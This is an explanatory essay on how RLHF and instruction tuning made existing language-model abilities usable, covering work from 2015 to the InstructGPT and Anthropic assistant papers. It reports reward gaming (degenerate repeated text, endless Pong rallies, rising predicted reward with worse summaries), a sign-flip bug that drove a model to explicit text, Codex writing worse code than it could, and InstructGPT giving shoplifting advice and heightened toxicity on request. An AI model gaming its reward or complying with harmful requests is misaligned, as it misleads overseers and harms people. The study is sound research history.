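# How alignment techniques make existing AI capabilities usable, and what that means for safety research

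## What a model can do and what people can use it for

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend. Researchers developed several of them because they worried about what far more capable systems might one day do. The same methods helped turn the language models of the 2020s from programs that only a patient specialist could steer into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Researchers still disagree about how much of that change the methods caused and whether it made AI safer.

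### From base model to assistant

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous quantity of writing. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow requests.

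The difference between what a model can do and what people can use it for shows as soon as someone makes a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced its InstructGPT models, gives an example. OpenAI asked its base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a sensible continuation, since a page with one such line on it may well be a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is a very different job from carrying out the user's task.

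*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows GPT-3 responding to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options and no answer. According to the paper, the prompt was chosen to illustrate this behaviour, and GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time. A base model may continue a question with a reply, but also with text from a worksheet, forum thread or quiz, so users have to write prompts that make a reply the most likely continuation.

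Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, developers can reward correct answers directly. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and it requires no training.

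The boundary between a base model and an assistant is less sharp than these definitions suggest. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for the chat versions. Some safety methods also now start before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data so that the base model already leans towards good behaviour.

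### Latent, usable and deployed capability

Whether GPT-3 could explain the moon landing depends on what "could" means. A latent capability is something a model does not do when a user simply asks, but that people can get it to do with little added information. A usable capability is something the model does reliably when an ordinary user asks. A deployed capability is a usable one that a developer has released and that people use. Elicitation is bringing out a latent capability through prompting, training or tools.

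A model can have abilities that its users don't see in its output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early example from OpenAI involving Codex, a GPT model with extra training on computer code. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by either three correct solutions to other problems or three solutions with subtle bugs of the kind that let a program run but return the wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An explicit instruction to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little. Because the same model did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it was able to write better code than it was writing. They also considered whether the unusual input had simply confused the model, but thought this was unlikely to matter much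 because the public code in its training data is full of ordinary mistakes.

People may not use a capability even when it is usable. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the distance between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. Among subscribers on the same paid plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) drew on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Among active users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used the reasoning feature.

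These numbers measure how much reasoning text the model generates, not how much users benefit, and a median user may just have easier questions. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in people using its product more. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed this out, and made the better point that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. If a tool fails too often at a task, people lose nothing by not using it for that task, and part of what looks like slow adoption is then a capability that was never usable.

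### Three barriers

Latent capabilities mostly go undeployed because the model does not do what the user asks, fails too often, or behaves in ways that would make any developer unwilling to release it.

Instruction tuning and RLHF address a model's failure to do what the user asks, and for simple requests this failure may be surprisingly easy to reduce. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a base model and, without further training, applied three handwritten rules that adjust its word probabilities as it writes. One rule makes the model steadily more likely to stop, another makes a few words and formatting symbols less likely, and the third penalises words already in the reply. An automatic judge preferred the resulting replies to those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model about 24% of the time, which is far from parity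 but better than the less than 10% for base models without the rules. The rules contain no information about subjects such as recipes or moon landings, so whatever was good in those replies came from pretraining.

Reliability is harder to achieve. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the whole task, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Measured success rates for AI agents (models that act through a scaffold) also fall steeply as tasks get longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, found that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take 25 minutes. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but in these measurements, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the length of the feasible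 task by a factor of about five, and many employers would want more than 80%.

Models become more reliable through training on problems with checkable answers, reasoning at length before they reply, and scaffolds that let them run their own code and try again. Human feedback also helps. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the reply should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But few people would call a reward for passing a software test an alignment technique. To the extent that poor reliability limited use, alignment research can take only part of the credit or blame for the use that followed.

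Some behaviour also makes a model unfit to release to customers. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported for the business magazine Fortune that GPT-3's output could be sexist, racist and Islamophobic and tended to veer into violence. Human feedback reduced this somewhat. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better, which made the release problem worse. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its new models might be easier to misuse.

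By 2025 the worry had moved from offensive text to weapons. Several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. A safeguard is a measure inside or around a released model that blocks misuse or harmful actions, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring for abuse after release. None of these is dependable alone, so developers use several together, an approach the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth.

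### Two senses of "alignment"

In the InstructGPT work, alignment meant getting a model to do what its user wants, including things the user would take for granted, such as not making up facts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to match the preferences of about 40 contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI customers. They did not claim to have captured human values in general.

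The other sense of "alignment" is keeping powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. In *AI alignment topics*, a note for applicants to a research fund, Paul Christiano asked for work on the existential risk that AI will have irreversible and unintended effects on the course of society, and set short-term problems aside. Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and helped invent RLHF. The two senses get mixed up partly because the same people used the same word, and often the same method, for both.

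A model can be aligned with its user and still harm other people, for example by helping a fraudster. A model that refuses nearly every request harms few people but is of little use to anyone. Christiano has worried that if companies present such systems as alignment successes, the public will come to think the whole field is about "making AI systems inoffensive". Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, shared that worry but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present-day systems.

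The Codex experiment is decent evidence for Casper's side. OpenAI's researchers ran it because they were looking for problems that better models would not fix and might worsen. They found that the larger the model, the wider the gap between the code it could write and the code it wrote. Closing this gap today might be practice for closing it in a system whose mistakes matter far more. But RLHF depends on people who can tell a good reply from a bad one, and the Codex researchers regarded full alignment as an open problem where the model knows more than its judges. Ouyang and colleagues likewise presented RLHF as a building block for aligning superhuman systems, but conceded that their work did not directly address the problems that arise only with such systems. Success with users is therefore some evidence about serious harm, but that evidence is weakest for the systems that worry people most.

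### The claim, in four parts

People who argue that alignment research has sped up AI or made it useful tend to give the same account, which contains four separate claims.

1. The ability was already present in the model.
2. An alignment technique made it usable.
3. Use then jumped.
4. Safety lagged behind: people were relying on the ability before anyone had adequate safeguards for it or understood it well.

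Any of these can fail while the others hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

OpenAI described its further training of GPT-3 as a way to "unlock" what the model could already do, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is suggestive, but a small share of the training budget could still account for a large share of the learning. It is also unclear what counts as a new capability. On the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023), in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, considered instruction following a new capability. Another user, Jozdien, replied that GPT-3 already had it behind a more general interface, because a prompt laid out as questions and answers brings it out. Both knew the same facts but differed over how much help a model may receive before its success counts as something new. A test of whether a capability was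 already present has to set that limit in advance.

Testing whether an alignment technique increased use requires comparing the same model with and without it, because larger models, better data, lower prices and a friendlier interface all arrived in the same years, and any of them could have brought in users. The growth itself is the easiest part to document. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT went from one million users in 2022 to more than 800 million a week by January 2026, and in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) the company recalled being "shocked" at the speed of adoption. Yet OpenAI had deployed an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to its customers in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, so a usable model was evidently not enough by itself. Judging whether safety lagged requires knowing when a risk became real, when people were first exposed to it, and when a working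 safeguard was in place.

If much of this turns out to be true, safety researchers need to decide what to do about capability spillover. This is an increase in what AI can do, or in how fast it advances, that comes from work meant to make AI safe. The rule in Christiano's funding note is to favour work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the spillover depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another laboratory would have found the same method six months later, the researcher who found it first brought the capability forward by only six months.

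Safety researchers want developers to use their methods, but developers avoid methods with a high alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses on some tasks because it was aligned. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as a reason to keep the tax low, and *Alignment Pretraining* gave the same reason four years later. But developers will adopt a method fastest if it has a negative tax, meaning that it improves the product, and that improvement is the spillover that Christiano's rule is supposed to limit.

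## 2015 to 2021: learning from human judgements begins as safety research

RLHF began as the first step of a larger safety plan. In 2015 Christiano started writing about training AI systems on people's judgements of their actions, which seemed the simplest plausible way to align them. Christiano expected problems with the simple version, because a capable enough system would do things that people could not judge. But the methods that might fix this also relied on learning from human judgements, which nobody had yet made work at the scale of modern machine learning.

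One of those methods was iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It builds up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Another was debate, in which two models argue against each other and a person decides which has the better case. In both, AI helps people judge work that they could not judge alone. Leike and others proposed a similar plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Their plan separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it.

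Christiano has recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, and so took little interest in the deeper problems of doing so. In *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on Arbital, Christiano explained that researchers can label a set of photographs once and train any number of models on it, whereas feedback applies only to the answers of one particular model. Those answers change as the model learns, so people have to keep rating them. He proposed training an evaluator to predict the human ratings and using it to provide most of the feedback. He also raised the possibility of asking people to compare answers instead of scoring them, since scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved.

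That is RLHF in outline. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano called it "the most basic thing you can do". He gave legislation as an example of work that people could not judge well enough to use RLHF. If an AI system drafts two infrastructure bills, a reader will find it very hard to know which one would turn out better.

### Backflips and video games

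In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the actions that earn a high reward more likely. Someone has to define the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score and hard for a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to learn the reward from human judgements instead. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, usually in three to five seconds. A neural network learned a reward that predicted their choices, and the program trained on that reward while the contractors continued to compare new clips.

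On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program improved substantially at most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm that used the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score increases only when a car is overtaken.

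These results largely answered the objection about cost. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. For an Atari run, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Once human feedback costs about as much as the computing, reducing its cost further does not save much.

They also trained behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. The network controlling the robot started from random settings, so in this first demonstration human feedback created a skill rather than bringing out an existing one. The idea that RLHF mainly makes existing abilities usable comes from applying it to language models, which have already learned a great deal before RLHF begins.

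The same experiments produced an early example of a learned reward going wrong. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The program was maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the goal.

### The method on a language model

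Christiano wanted to move to language quickly. A prototype in mid-2017, using an older type of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI hoping to start with human feedback and go on to debate, built up a larger team in 2018. The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which used a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Christiano then took over the team, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) refined the method on models built like GPT-3.

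Their task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The method has four steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on posts paired with summaries that the posters themselves had written. Their filtered dataset had 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for testing.
2. **Comparisons.** Contractors read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better one. The released dataset has 64,832 of these choices.
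3. **A reward model.** The researchers took a copy of the model from step 1 and gave it a new output, a single number r(x, y) for how good summary y is for post x. They trained it to predict the contractors' choices.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the model from step 1 to write summaries with a high r, while penalising it for moving away from where it started.

For step 3, let y₁ be the summary that the contractor preferred and y₂ the other one. The training minimises the average of

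loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. If the two summaries have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that the contractor prefers y₁. If y₁ is ahead by 2, it predicts 88%. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

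For step 4, write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives to summary y, and π(y|x) for the probability under the model in training. The model in training receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become twice as likely as it was at the start gets a penalty of β log 2, or about 0.7β. The average of the logarithm over the model's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

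The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories cheerfully, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the reward model apparently scored very highly.

### From copying to summarising

Ziegler and colleagues had contractors choose the best of four continuations of a story. After training on about 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive, happy text, and 86% when the aim was vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no better results. Because so few choices were enough, the model could probably write cheerfully already and only needed to learn that people preferred cheerful text.

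Training went worse for summaries, because it rewarded copying instead of summarising. After 60,000 choices the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble. On Reddit, contractors preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly better than the model's summaries. The researchers suspected that some contractors were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. Copied summaries were in fact more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 of the trained model's were accurate, against 6 of the original model's.

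A well-known accident in this project showed that the method can make bad behaviour common as efficiently as good behaviour. A programming mistake flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model aimed for the text people would like least while still writing natural English. The researchers had told contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

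Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into getting good human judgements. They gave the contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check. Contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on these comparisons, produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

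On this task, human feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did, a striking finding for companies that sell language models. However, the trained models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference scores by about five percentage points. The researchers also could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from thousands of hours of careful human work. The result still seems solid, because another group reproduced the work on openly available models of several sizes in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024).

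The reward model still predicted human judgements imperfectly. Light training against it improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, summaries with a higher predicted reward were worse.

### How far the penalty lets a model move

The penalised reward has an exact optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check how well their training was doing. Each reply's best probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

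π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies. To see why, substitute π\* into the average penalised reward. It becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Training cannot change Z(x), and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best the model can do is to match π\*.

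Suppose 2% of a model's replies to a request are useful, and these earn 5β more reward than the others, which all score equally. Training multiplies the odds of a useful reply by exp(5), or about 148, raising them from 1:49 to 148:49, a probability of about 75%. A user who needed fifty attempts on average to get a useful reply now usually gets one on the first attempt, even though the model could already write every useful reply before training.

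The same advantage does very different things to other starting points:

| Useful replies before training | Useful replies at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 6,700 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 6.7 million |

These figures are for useful replies as a group, since the exact wording of any long reply is extremely unlikely from the start. A type of reply that starts at one in a billion would need an advantage of almost 22 to reach 75%. So RLHF with a firm penalty is very good at making occasional behaviour common but very poor at producing behaviour the starting model almost never shows. In the cheerful-writing task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β so that the KL divergence was 10. A divergence of 10 can make a type of continuation certain only if the starting model would have written it at least about once in 22,000 tries.

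In practice, training can go further because developers choose the penalty and the starting point. If they train again from the trained model with the same advantage, the odds are multiplied by 148 again. Five rounds would raise a reply's odds from one in a billion to about 72 to 1. Developers can also relax the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues pushed one model to a divergence of 250 while studying what happens when training goes too far, though its summaries were poor.

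In practice, training can reward only what the model writes. Ziegler and colleagues used two million attempts per run, so a one-in-a-billion reply would have had about a 0.2% chance of appearing at all. Rewarding partial successes gets around this limit. A robot with random settings will hardly ever do a backflip, but it may tip over further in one clip than in another. If the clips where it tips further are rewarded, tipping over becomes common and better attempts start to appear. The 2017 robot presumably learned this way. A language model might acquire new skills in the same way if training ran long enough and rewarded the intermediate steps.

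### Instruction tuning for performance

OpenAI's researchers did this work for capabilities as well as safety. Ziegler and colleagues gave reasons why it was important for both. For capabilities, they thought that dialogue in particular would need human feedback, because it is hard to define the goal of a conversation without the person in it. Stiennon and colleagues put more weight on safety. They worried that AI systems' mistakes would become harder to spot and more dangerous, but they also warned that people could use the same techniques to make a model more manipulative.

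Other researchers wanted only to improve performance. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google sought better "zero-shot" results, meaning success at a task from a description, without worked examples. They noted that this would bring language models to a broader audience. They started with a model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of reviews. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into instructions, and they trained the model on the mixture. To test it fairly, they left every dataset of the type they were testing out of the training. The model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The extra training took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining, similar to OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.

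Two checks suggest that FLAN learned to recognise what people were asking for. A model trained on the same tasks without the instructions did substantially worse on new tasks. On tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which a base model does anyway, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets. Both results are what one would expect if the base model already had most of the abilities but had trouble telling which one the user wanted.

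Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up all of a small model's capacity. But Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got gains from a model with only 3 billion parameters. They suggested that the results might differ because they had used a different kind of pretraining or more varied instructions. Their main model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of types T0 had not trained on.

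Sanh and colleagues also showed that GPT-3's performance could depend on how a task was worded. They gave it ten wordings of the same yes-or-no task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. The wording from the original GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%. The other nine did about as well as guessing, with a median of 53%. An ordinary user would have had no reason to choose the original paper's wording over the others.

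Other researchers had proposed that language models can do new tasks because pretraining text happens to contain so many kinds of task. Sanh and colleagues wanted to know whether deliberately training on many tasks would have the same effect. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues gave alignment as a reason. OpenAI had released its early instruction-following model to customers eight months before FLAN appeared, so safety researchers may have developed instruction tuning first, but it is hard to believe that the technique would have been delayed for long without them.

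Fewer groups discovered RLHF independently, but some did. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014 on much simpler control problems. The KL penalty came from work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings, separately from OpenAI's work that year. OpenAI's team contributed scale, better data and several years of persistence with a method that at first barely worked. Someone else would probably have combined these ideas eventually, though we can't tell from these papers how much later.

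FLAN and T0 were also some way from being products. Their training data came from academic datasets, mostly with short answers that a program could score. Neither team asked people which replies they preferred. A model trained this way can classify film reviews correctly but still write them badly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead started from prompts its customers had typed.

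## 2022: InstructGPT makes an existing model follow instructions

Customers rarely sent GPT-3 instructions, presumably because it did not reliably follow them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore started by asking contractors to make up requests, some based on the uses customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI used these requests to train an early version of InstructGPT, which it released in January 2021. Customers who tried that version typed instructions, and OpenAI notified them before using their prompts to train the InstructGPT models it presented a year later. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each customer and kept some customers' prompts for testing only. Almost half of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, and about 96% were in English.

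Training went through the same stages as the earlier work on summaries, with a different set of prompts for each:

| Stage | Prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000, mostly written by contractors | a good reply to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000, mostly from customers | a ranking of four to nine replies to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000, all from customers | nothing |

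Ranking nine replies to a prompt gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the researchers got far more comparisons than prompts. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three, because a larger one needed much more compute and was unstable to train.

OpenAI picked contractors who were good at recognising sensitive text and whose rankings agreed with the researchers'. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about.

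### A small model beats a large one

In the main test, contractors compared the models' replies to prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The researchers also tested GPT-3 with a fixed text containing worked examples before each prompt, to show the model that it should follow instructions. They chose this text through a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best one. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

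The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the worked examples. The small model surely knew much less about the world, but most customers' requests did not need much knowledge, and a mediocre answer is more useful than a well-informed continuation of the question. The result is strong evidence that the small model was more useful for everyday requests, but only weak evidence about which model could solve harder problems.

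The comparison might have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the test prompts for a model that follows instructions. The researchers therefore repeated it with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. New contractors who had not produced any training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did. However, none of the judges had written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

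Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of the largest GPT-3 on academic data, one on about a million examples from the collection behind FLAN and the other on about a million from the collection behind T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The academic versions were about as good as GPT-3 with the worked examples. Question answering and classification, which dominate these collections, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. A model trained only on OpenAI's demonstrations also beat the academic versions, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from having the right prompts and good replies to them rather than from reinforcement learning.

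OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022 and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It trained these models on the same human feedback data as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness over GPT-3 depends on how it is measured. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the share of answers that another model judged both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 69% for the largest InstructGPT. When people judged the answers, Ouyang and colleagues found "small but significant" improvements, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic judge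 exaggerated the gains. The finding that InstructGPT made things up half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text is firmer, because it came from the contractors' ratings.

InstructGPT had also learned to hedge. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. They suspected it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned that preference.

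To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. The average scores for the largest models, where higher is more toxic, were:

| Instruction before the opening | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

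GPT-3's toxicity score varied by about 0.05 between its least and most toxic settings, and InstructGPT's by about 0.20. Training did not change the default score, but it made the model roughly four times as responsive to what the user wanted, whether that was less toxic text or more. The 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT was even more toxic when told to be offensive, scoring 0.512.

InstructGPT also followed harmful requests that GPT-3 had failed to follow. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice on shoplifting. GPT-3's failure to follow instructions had been a crude safeguard against casual misuse, and alignment training removed it.

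Ouyang and colleagues knew this and left refusals for later work. They pointed out that what a model should refuse depends on where people use it, and that a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. Meanwhile OpenAI relied on measures outside the model. It reviewed customers' applications before they launched, offered filters for unsafe text and monitored for misuse.

### The alignment tax

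Training on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at some academic tasks. The researchers reduced this alignment tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the largest models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. DROP and SQuAD test reading comprehension, and DROP often requires arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

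| Task | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
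| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

To mix in the text, they added to the RLHF objective the term

γ · E[log π(x)],

where x is a passage from the pretraining data, π(x) is the probability that the model gives to it, E is the average over passages and γ sets the strength. The model thus gets credit for predicting ordinary text as well as it used to. For every reply that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight of these passages, which doubled the training time. Contractors liked the resulting replies about as much as before.

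In tests on the smallest model, the researchers tried a simpler remedy, strengthening the KL penalty. Even a hundredfold increase did not fully restore the lost scores, and the replies earned much less reward. The scores probably didn't fully recover because the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve how the model handles other kinds of text.

The paper's abstract reports only "minimal performance regressions", which seems to understate the loss on DROP without examples, where mixing in pretraining text recovered very little. With examples, the final model nearly matched GPT-3, so it evidently could still solve most of these problems but no longer did so without examples. One possible reason is that DROP scores an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence loses points. Worked examples show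 the model what form of answer to give. If that is right, RLHF made some usable capabilities latent while making latent ones usable for the tasks customers cared about.

### Larger models pay less

Researchers at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, found that alignment training can improve a model's performance instead of reducing it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that modest alignment interventions help more as models grow, without making large models perform worse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then compared models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained with full RLHF, with their base models on seven benchmarks.

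Small models got worse on a wide range of tests, a loss that Bai and colleagues called severe. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters outperformed their base models when given no worked examples and matched them when given some. Training on ordinary conversation even improved the programming of models already given extra training on code. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models forget less when they learn something new and warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions.

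RLHF improved the large models only on prompts without worked examples. Such examples already show a base model what kind of answer to give, so this result is what we would expect if RLHF mainly taught the models to recognise the task without examples.

OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's and still did worse on some benchmarks after alignment training, so size cannot fully explain why the companies' results differed. Anthropic's benchmarks were mostly multiple choice, whereas OpenAI's biggest losses came on tasks where the model has to write the answer itself. The one benchmark on which Anthropic's large models did not improve was TriviaQA, which normally requires written answers. The difference in task format therefore helps reconcile the two results, although the companies' training methods also differed.

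Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also trained its models to avoid harm. Contractors talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, as an example of what to discourage. The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other, and people could easily provoke a model trained only to be helpful into behaving badly. Training on both kinds of data produced an assistant that was very helpful and much less harmful, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

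Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training, because aligned models would be easier to use and, if large, no less capable. If so, even a company that didn't care about safety would want the training.

### Measuring the gain in compute

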